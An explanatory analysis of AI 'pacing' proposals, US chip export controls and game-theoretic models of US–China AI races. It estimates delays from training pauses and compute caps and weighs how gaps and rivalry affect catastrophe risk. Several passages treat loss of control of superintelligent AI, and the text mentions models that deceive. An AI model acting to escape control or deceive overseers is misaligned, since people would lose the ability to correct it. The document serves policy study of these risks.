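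| American lead | Longest complete stop before China draws level | Longest period at half speed | Delay gained either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |

Working at half speed spreads the delay over a longer period but does not increase it. Of the three leads, only the 18-month one provides the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. The seven-month lead provides a little over half of the one-year minimum, and the three-month lead provides a quarter. A cautious government would also want to keep some of its lead. If it insisted on staying three months ahead, a three-month lead would leave no room to slow down. This is why export controls are part of Amodei's plan for slowing down as well as his plan for staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,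 Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

The rule also requires someone to measure the lead, and the estimates are too imprecise for that when the lead is short. An error of three months matters little to a government with an 18-month lead, but a government with an estimated lead of three months might have no lead. The result would also depend on which ability was measured, since a lead on cybersecurity tests might not match the lead in military planning or AI research.

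Two arguments suggest the rule is too strict. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will too, because they will have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If, for illustration, half of China's progress came from copying, then American labs moving at half speed would slow Chinese labs to three-quarters of their old speed. A seven-month lead would then last 28 months instead of 14, and the delay gained would be 14 months.

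Parrack argues instead that the rule measures the wrong thing. Months of lead get used up, but a compute advantage speeds up research for as long as it lasts. If American labs can do research 1.9 times as fast, they could cut their speed almost by half without falling behind and spend the spare compute on safety and security, or on running AI across the economy. However, the lead has stayed at a few months despite this advantage, presumably because copying offsets it. Parrack's proposal therefore depends on stopping theft and distillation first.

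Ordinary safety rules barely shorten the lead. Alexander looked at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 to $75 billion needed to train OpenAI's next big model. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of likely rules, such as outside audits. A company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. By his conversion of compute into time, that shortens the lead by three to six days.

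This is a good reply to people who say any safety law will hand the race to China. But it has little bearing on pacing, which is meant to slow development and so has to cost far more than 1 or 2 per cent.

### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a first attempt at pacing, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. On 1 December the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), which estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model behind this figure probably underestimates the effect slightly.

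Postponing the training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because those capabilities depend on all of Anthropic's research, which continues in the meantime. Its researchers can still improve algorithms and run experiments with the models they already have. When the postponed run begins in January, it can use what they learned, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

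Slowing the research itself would do more. Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. A wait has a larger effect than a single postponed run because it applies to every new model in turn. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would spend the wait working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence.)

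*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit research compute directly. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its chips for capabilities research. The paper proposes a cap of 15 per cent, with independent auditors checking how companies use their compute.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
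| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Wait 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI (Larsen and Dean) |

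All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from others using its model, so if the model is wrong, they are probably all wrong. They are also based on the assumption that the measures for waiting apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

Under Amodei's rule, if China did not also slow down, a three-month lead would cover a 14-day wait and a seven-month lead would cover a 60-day wait. The 15 per cent cap would need something closer to the 18-month lead. The measures that American companies have actually adopted are therefore well within the lead they already have. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks these measures are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's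 first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but after the second he thought 85 was closer.

### What safety researchers would do with the time

Extra time is useful only if people can use it to make AI safer, and Amodei thinks this has only recently become possible. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he saw little point in it, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with roughly the access employees have, to check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.

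A company that slows down could still use the time for other things, such as making its products cheaper or preparing a larger training run. Lifland and colleagues would therefore regulate by law how companies use their compute. One version of their proposal would have companies spend at least 70 per cent of it on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage them from using it for work meant to beat competitors. Auditors would then not have to decide whether a piece of research is about safety or capabilities, which is often hard to tell.

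Some of the time could also go to security work. Parrack sees protecting American labs from espionage as one of the main reasons to slow down, since the US can't rely on its lead until the labs are secure.

The biggest disagreement here is over how much time alignment work needs. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI systems helping with the research. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If so, a chip advantage can provide only a small part of the time needed, and an agreement with China would have to provide the rest. Amodei, however, estimates that the lead Anthropic hopes to have by 2028 would be about enough.

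### Whether anyone would spend the lead on caution

The argument so far treats the United States as a single developer, but its lead belongs to several competing companies. Anthropic's warning about neck-and-neck competition applies to them too. An 18-month lead over China would not stop Anthropic from worrying about OpenAI, and a company could easily use the lead to go faster. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits together, though he concedes that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support.

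The government could impose the limits on every American company at once. Lifland and colleagues think it could do this already with very little preparation. A larger lead over China would weaken the best argument against such a rule and make it easier to defend in Congress. This may be the most realistic way for chip controls to help, since they would not persuade companies to slow down voluntarily. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

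Another objection is that leads in AI do not last long enough to plan around. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Abiri mainly criticises the idea that countries should give up safety rules to get ahead, which makes little sense if the advantage disappears within months. The same evidence counts against a plan to build a lead now and use it for safety work later.

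Supporters of tighter controls can reply that the gap shrank while Chinese labs were still renting, smuggling and distilling freely. The thirteen months are a fair test of leaky controls but not of the tighter ones that Anthropic wants. A difference in test scores is also a poor measure of time, since scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. These are reasonable points, but the 12 to 24 month lead is still a forecast about a policy that nobody has tried. Abiri's argument also leads to a simpler conclusion, that governments should regulate now rather than wait for a lead. Alexander's calculation supports this for ordinary safety rules, because they cost so little.

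The hardest objection to answer is that a promise to slow down later may not be kept. Supporting chip controls now and making that promise is easy. But when the time comes to slow down, the leading company will have more to lose, and politicians may see the lead as something to protect, as some already do. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that Amodei's plan would hurt American chances of reaching superintelligence first and of producing the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks mandatory inspections and tests would make it harder for American developers to catch up with China in open-weight models. Another worry, from formal models of AI races, is that a side far behind may take more risks to catch up.

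Anthropic's record is the best available evidence on whether a company would keep such a promise, and it is mixed. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but says it doesn't always. He is also uneasy about its strategy of staying at the front to set an example, because this encourages other companies to race as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei admits a version of this problem, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The 14-day wait is a real commitment, but it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

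The obvious remedy is to make companies commit before the lead arrives. Audited reports on how they use their compute, evaluators inside the labs and a waiting period set by law would all be harder to abandon than a promise. Congress has so far moved faster on chips than on such commitments. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei is asking for: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. All three deal with chips or chipmaking machines, and none would require an American company to slow down.

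## Whether a wider gap makes the side behind take more risks

Chinese developers that fall further behind because of chip controls might start skipping safety work to catch up. The plan to gain time with the controls assumes that these developers would only slow down. If they also skipped safety work, the controls would make them less careful while giving American developers more time to be careful.

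Nobody can rerun a technology race with a different gap to see what changes, so most of the argument rests on game theory. Researchers write down what each side wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. These models leave out nearly everything about real countries, but they are useful for seeing what someone has to assume to conclude that a wider gap is safer or more dangerous.

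### When only the winner's AI can cause a disaster

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

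A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between the best team and the second-best Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore gives up as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses that level because it is the highest at which the laggard won't compete. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the gap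 is at least as large as the enmity.

| Gap between the top two teams | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0 |

In this model a wider gap always makes the race safer. The side behind cuts corners on safety, and at an enmity of 1 it takes no precautions at all unless the gap is large enough to remove the danger completely. But it loses the race, and only the winner's AI can do any damage. The race is dangerous when the side behind is close enough to force the leader to cut corners too.

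Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when nobody knows in advance how large the gap will be. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means larger gaps on average. With *n* teams and μ no greater than the enmity *e*, the average risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). For two teams with an enmity of 1, the average risk is 67 per cent when μ is 1. When μ is greater than the enmity, a longer formula applies, which gives 23 per cent when μ is 4. Adding more teams raises the risk.

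Because the risk depends on the gap divided by the enmity, a policy can widen the gap without lowering the risk. If chip controls raised the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. Reducing enmity lowers the risk, just as widening the gap does. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If every company pledged half, and minded the money going to good causes only 40 per cent as much as a disaster, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.625. At a gap of 0.5, the risk would drop from 50 per cent to 20 per cent.

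### When the laggard can gamble

In practice, the side that is behind can deploy a system it only half understands before the race is over, and hope for the best. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that can do this.

Each state's knowledge of the technology starts at level 1 or 2 and may rise to level 3. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least, so deploying it is riskier than deploying a version one level below. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives both sides −1. Because *e* is always below 1, both sides would rather lose than have a disaster.

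In a simplified version of the laggard's decision, it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses as it would have anyway. Deploying now is worthwhile if the laggard's enmity, *e*, is greater than *d*/(*w* + *d*). With a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 2 per cent chance of winning, the laggard deploys only if its enmity is above 0.83. If the chance of winning rises to 30 per cent and the chance of disaster stays the same, an enmity above 0.25 is enough.

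A weak laggard usually holds back, while a capable and hostile one deploys technology before it is safe. If the hostile laggard catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better and has a fair chance of winning if it waits. Stafford and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a gap is riskier than a tie if the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's weaker technology is above a threshold. If the product is somewhat lower, a tie is riskier, because a laggard that was holding back starts to deploy once it catches up. If the product is very low, both sides wait until the technology is safe.

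The leader can also take more risks. If a disaster would hurt both sides, a leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a reason to deploy early and end the race before that happens.

Controls that push the laggard far behind can reduce the danger, since in the paper's model a laggard with no real chance of winning gives up. But in another version of the model, no level of knowledge is completely safe and one side can be two levels behind. There, a large gap was more dangerous than a small one or a tie if enmity was high and the laggard's weaker technology still worked well. The danger depends on whether the laggard has anything worth gambling on, which it can have even when it is far behind.

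In the same model, sharing safety research with a rival can increase the total risk of disaster, though both supporters and opponents of racing favour sharing it. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard holds back when deploying its most powerful version carries an 18 per cent chance of disaster. If better safety methods reduce that to 16 per cent, the laggard deploys and the total risk goes up. Larger improvements reduce the total risk, and the problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who would have deployed anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to share safety research only once it reduces the risk substantially.

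### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium can be in each country's own interest. They allow for the possibility that a disaster would be many times worse than losing the race. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned.

Two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of its superintelligence. The model has four other quantities:

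- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is how much better it is to win than to lose. At 1, the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to both states, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is small, the more capable side almost always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on it, so a trailing state that does this shrinks a gap of 0.2 to 0.05.

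According to the paper's appendix, if the leader pauses, the laggard will join it only if *C*, the cost the laggard assigns to a catastrophe, is at least *W*(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))*P*/0.15 − 1. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, this comes to 5.18*P* − 1. When the two are level, *P* is 0.5 and the laggard will pause if *C* is at least 1.59. With a gap of 0.2, *P* is 0.88 and *C* has to be at least 3.56, so the laggard must think a catastrophe more than twice as bad before it will pause.

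The leader becomes more cautious as the gap grows. When the two sides are level, neither will pause while the other races unless *C* is at least 8.86. With a gap of 0.2, the leader will pause while the other races if *C* is at least 1.35. Together, the thresholds give the following outcomes, with the chance of a catastrophe in each.

| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | No gap | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
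|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race: 15% | Both race: 15% | Only the laggard races: 1.1% |
| 2 | Both pause or both race: 0 or 15% | Only the laggard races: 5.7% | Only the laggard races: 1.1% |
| 5 | Both pause or both race: 0 or 15% | Both pause: 0 | Both pause: 0 |

Roussel and colleagues call it "Preemption" when both sides race and "Safe Harmony" when both pause. They use "Trust" for cases where either of these outcomes is stable and each side does what it expects the other to do. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

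The middle row matters most for chip controls. Falling behind makes the laggard race when it might have paused, but it also makes the laggard less likely to win, so the chance of a catastrophe is 5.7 per cent at a gap of 0.2 and 1.1 per cent at a gap of 0.4. Both figures are much lower than the 15 per cent from a race between equals, but higher than the zero that the two countries could have had by trusting each other when they were level. Someone who thinks that the United States and China would never have agreed to pause should therefore welcome the gap, and someone who thinks they might have should regret it. *The IAEA Solution* studies a related model in which the leader shares technology in return for the laggard's restraint. It also finds that when the prize for leading is large, a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

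The bottom row is more encouraging. If both governments think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, a gap leads both to pause. The leader will pause whatever the laggard does, so the laggard no longer has to fear being tricked, and it fears a catastrophe enough to pause too. This result depends on each government's own estimate of *C*, which may be very different from the true value.

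It also helps if the loser keeps some of the benefits. With a 30 per cent share, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.2 falls from 3.56 to 2.19. American promises to share the benefits of AI could therefore have some of the same effect as a chip advantage, if Beijing believed them.

The low percentages in the table come partly from the assumption that the race ends as soon as one state builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own. If a careful leader couldn't stop a careless laggard from doing so, the true risk would be closer to the laggard's 15 per cent.

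### When a laggard can race without adding danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are much less worried about the side that is behind. Their model has two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, and it ends both companies' profits.

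Since only the frontier is dangerous, the side behind can race without putting anyone at risk until it catches up. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the side behind races until it catches up, and the two then advance together. If the frontier is already some way past what safety research can handle, the leader may keep racing for a while before slowing, or may never slow.

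Whether this happens depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once the frontier is ahead of safety. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both companies race. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium. Between these limits, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do. In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.

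A company's expectations about its rival can affect whether it races, even when the payoffs are close. In one intermediate case, a leader that is slightly ahead and expects the laggard to race forever earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. It therefore races, although both companies would be better off if they slowed down together.

Fudenberg and Koh's model can be extended to include a laggard that chip controls hold back. Suppose the laggard's top speed is *v* instead of 1, the two companies start level with safety research, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of it. The leader then prefers slowing down together to racing off alone if the hazard is at least α(1 − *g*) − β(*v* − *g*). With the numbers above, this threshold is 0.5 when the laggard can go at full speed, 0.75 when its top speed is 0.75, and 1 when it can go no faster than safety research.

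So slowing the laggard makes the leader less willing to slow down. When a leader slows down against a fast rival, the rival slows down in return and takes less of the leader's profits, but a rival that can't go fast anyway has no such slowdown to offer. Such controls do help a leader that has already decided to slow down and doesn't trust the laggard to follow. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and moves at the speed of safety research, 0.5, a laggard with a top speed of 1 catches up in 0.2 units of time. A laggard with a top speed of 0.6 needs a whole unit, and one with a top speed of 0.5 never catches up.

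In this model, a chip advantage can therefore replace trust, but it can't give the side ahead a reason to be careful. That fits the worry that American companies might use a larger lead to go faster, and it strengthens the case for laws that make them slow down. A government that cared about the harm from a disaster, and not only the lost profits, would need less persuading to be careful.

### What each side can see

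AI companies have internal models that outsiders haven't seen, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can race without being caught and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. When the hazard is between the two limits, pacing survives only if *L* is short enough. In their constant-hazard example, the longest delay that works is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. The delay can be longer at a higher hazard because a company that cheats has more to lose. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside companies, which Amodei also wants.

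Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes stopping permanent and examines what happens when each company learns only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, each may keep racing until there is a disaster, even though both would like to stop together. The same thing happens if each thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops. This is a concern for chip controls because, as Rendall and colleagues argue, racing encourages secrecy.

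Knowing more about capabilities doesn't always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically to win if they are close. On balance, states take less risk when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is so decisive that a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

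People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage are describing a race of that kind. So on their view, publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese models could be dangerous if the two are close. If controls create a wide gap, it is better for both sides to know about it.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the idea on pairs of people recruited online, who played companies racing to develop a technology. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, compared with about 1 or 2 points for a typical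 round.

Choosing Unsafe increased the player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe half the time would have a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of risk appetite didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it disappeared when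 the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead didn't lower the odds.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When a player was level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that falling behind makes them reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are only associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the game so far.

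The risk in the game differs from loss of control in two ways. It was private, meaning a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and it applied only to players who won or tied. Players who expected to lose could therefore choose Unsafe without expecting a setback. A country that lost control of a powerful AI would suffer along with everyone else, which should make it more careful than these players were. But its rival would suffer too, and the game doesn't capture the leader's temptation to rush to keep the other side from losing control. Stafford and colleagues found that their results about the gap also held with private risk, except that the leader no longer had this reason to hurry.

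In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Both of the original experimenters were co-authors, so this was not an independent replication. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and each model's play varied much less than the humans' did.

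The effect of falling behind was just as inconsistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When it was prompted to act as a risk-seeking company, the pattern reversed, with 63 per cent in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. The reversal may be because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

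The models may not always have understood the game. In a separate check, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The results are a poor guide to how governments would behave, and a weak guide even to how AI agents would behave if a government relied on them in a race.

### Why the models disagree

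The biggest disagreement is over who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system is dangerous, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that only systems at the frontier are. In the models of Stafford and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, the side behind can also do harm. The right assumption probably depends on the disaster. If the main worry is that AI becomes uncontrollable above some level of capability, a Chinese system a year behind the frontier is at a level that American developers have already passed. If the worry is that a state will rush an unreliable system into its nuclear warning network or its cyber forces, a state that is behind can still do harm. A hostile government may be more willing to take that risk because it is losing.

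Enmity matters in nearly all of these models, and higher enmity never makes anyone safer in them. The models therefore count against a policy that provokes the other side while widening the gap, even when the gap itself is useful. They don't estimate how much hostility chip controls cause, which depends on how Beijing reacts.

China's best models are only months behind, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a weak one. A modest widening of the gap would probably leave China with systems worth taking risks on, and Stafford and colleagues see the most danger in that situation if enmity is high. However, their model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would make a rival give up.

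All four models also assume that the side behind advances by its own efforts, but a side that can wait and copy, as Chinese developers often do, has less to gain from a risky rush to catch up. The models account for safety work slowing development but not for the compute it uses. A chip shortage could therefore reduce safety work even at a lab that doesn't want to take more risks.

It would help to know whether Chinese labs have become less careful as the controls have tightened. Chinese safety commitments and testing have grown since 2024 with the controls in place, but this doesn't show what the labs would have done with more chips.

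## How controls change the number of developers at the frontier

Most of these models treat the United States and China as one player each, but several companies in each country build frontier AI, and chip controls can change how many there are. Each extra developer is another one that has to be careful. If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 per cent with five developers and 43 per cent with eleven.

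An agreement also has to cover each extra developer, which is harder when the developer is in a new country. Washington could impose one rule on all American companies, and Beijing could do the same in China, but a frontier lab in a third country would bring in another government with its own demands.

### What more competitors do to each developer

Competitors can also make each other less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where only the winner's system is dangerous, adding teams tends to shrink the gap between the best two, which pushes the leader to take fewer precautions. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five if all the teams know each other's capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

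The one exception is that a bigger field can be safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to influence the number of teams.

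Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a model of companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects a loss. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company even if it dropped out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

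The same threshold determines whether taking resources away reduces the risk. More resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when there are many companies, but they can make it safer when there are few, because each company has enough to work on safety as well as speed. So if chip controls reduced the field to a few companies, restricting those companies further could increase the risk. However, this result concerns resources across a whole industry, and export controls restrict only one country's part of it.

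### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Gan, separates two reasons why labs might go faster than is good for them as a group. One is the prize of commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is that a catastrophe would ruin every lab, but each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

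The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each lab picks the share of its compute that goes to capability research, and spends 5 per cent on safety whatever it picks. Going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A lab will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts the total danger by at least

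*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is how much a lab discounts the future each month (0.25 per cent), κ is how much a month's head start improves its odds of the prize (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (0.5 when there are three). For three labs this comes to about 8.3 per cent, of which 0.25 is plain impatience, 0.5 comes from the shared danger and 7.5 from the prize. Labs under a common rule would accept the month for a cut of only 0.25 per cent.

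| Labs | Share of compute on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize, the risk for three labs would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. If each lab first had to count all the danger it caused, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and the prize would account for only the remaining 39 per cent of the reduction. The order matters because each problem magnifies the other. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

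The levels in the table are not very reliable, because the 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The differences between rows are more useful. Losing one of three labs reduces the risk by 22 percentage points, and a rule that binds all three reduces it by 69. A rule that holds only one lab to the same pace leaves the risk at 57 per cent, because the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent.

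Gan's model assumes that all labs start level, but its formula for the prize can also show how falling behind changes a lab's odds of winning. A rival that will arrive seven months late has about 59 per cent of the odds of a level rival, and one 18 months late has 26 per cent. Controls could therefore weaken the pressure on American labs without driving any Chinese lab out of business, though a late lab could still cause a catastrophe when it arrived.

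### How controls shrink the field

Controls can reduce the number of developers at the frontier most directly by making frontier training too expensive for some Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's spending on AI infrastructure at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level, even with a forecast doubling to $139 billion in 2026. Most of this financial pressure would exist without controls, but scarce chips add to it.

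Chinese developers show signs of strain. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes them as squeezed by the new Commerce Department rule and by American companies' efforts to stop distillation. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. Within a single week in early December, it emerged that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all recruiting for robotics. *The Chip Squeeze Is Real. So Is the Strategic Bet* (Zhou, 2026) interprets this partly as a retreat from language models and partly as a bet that robots will depend less on compute.

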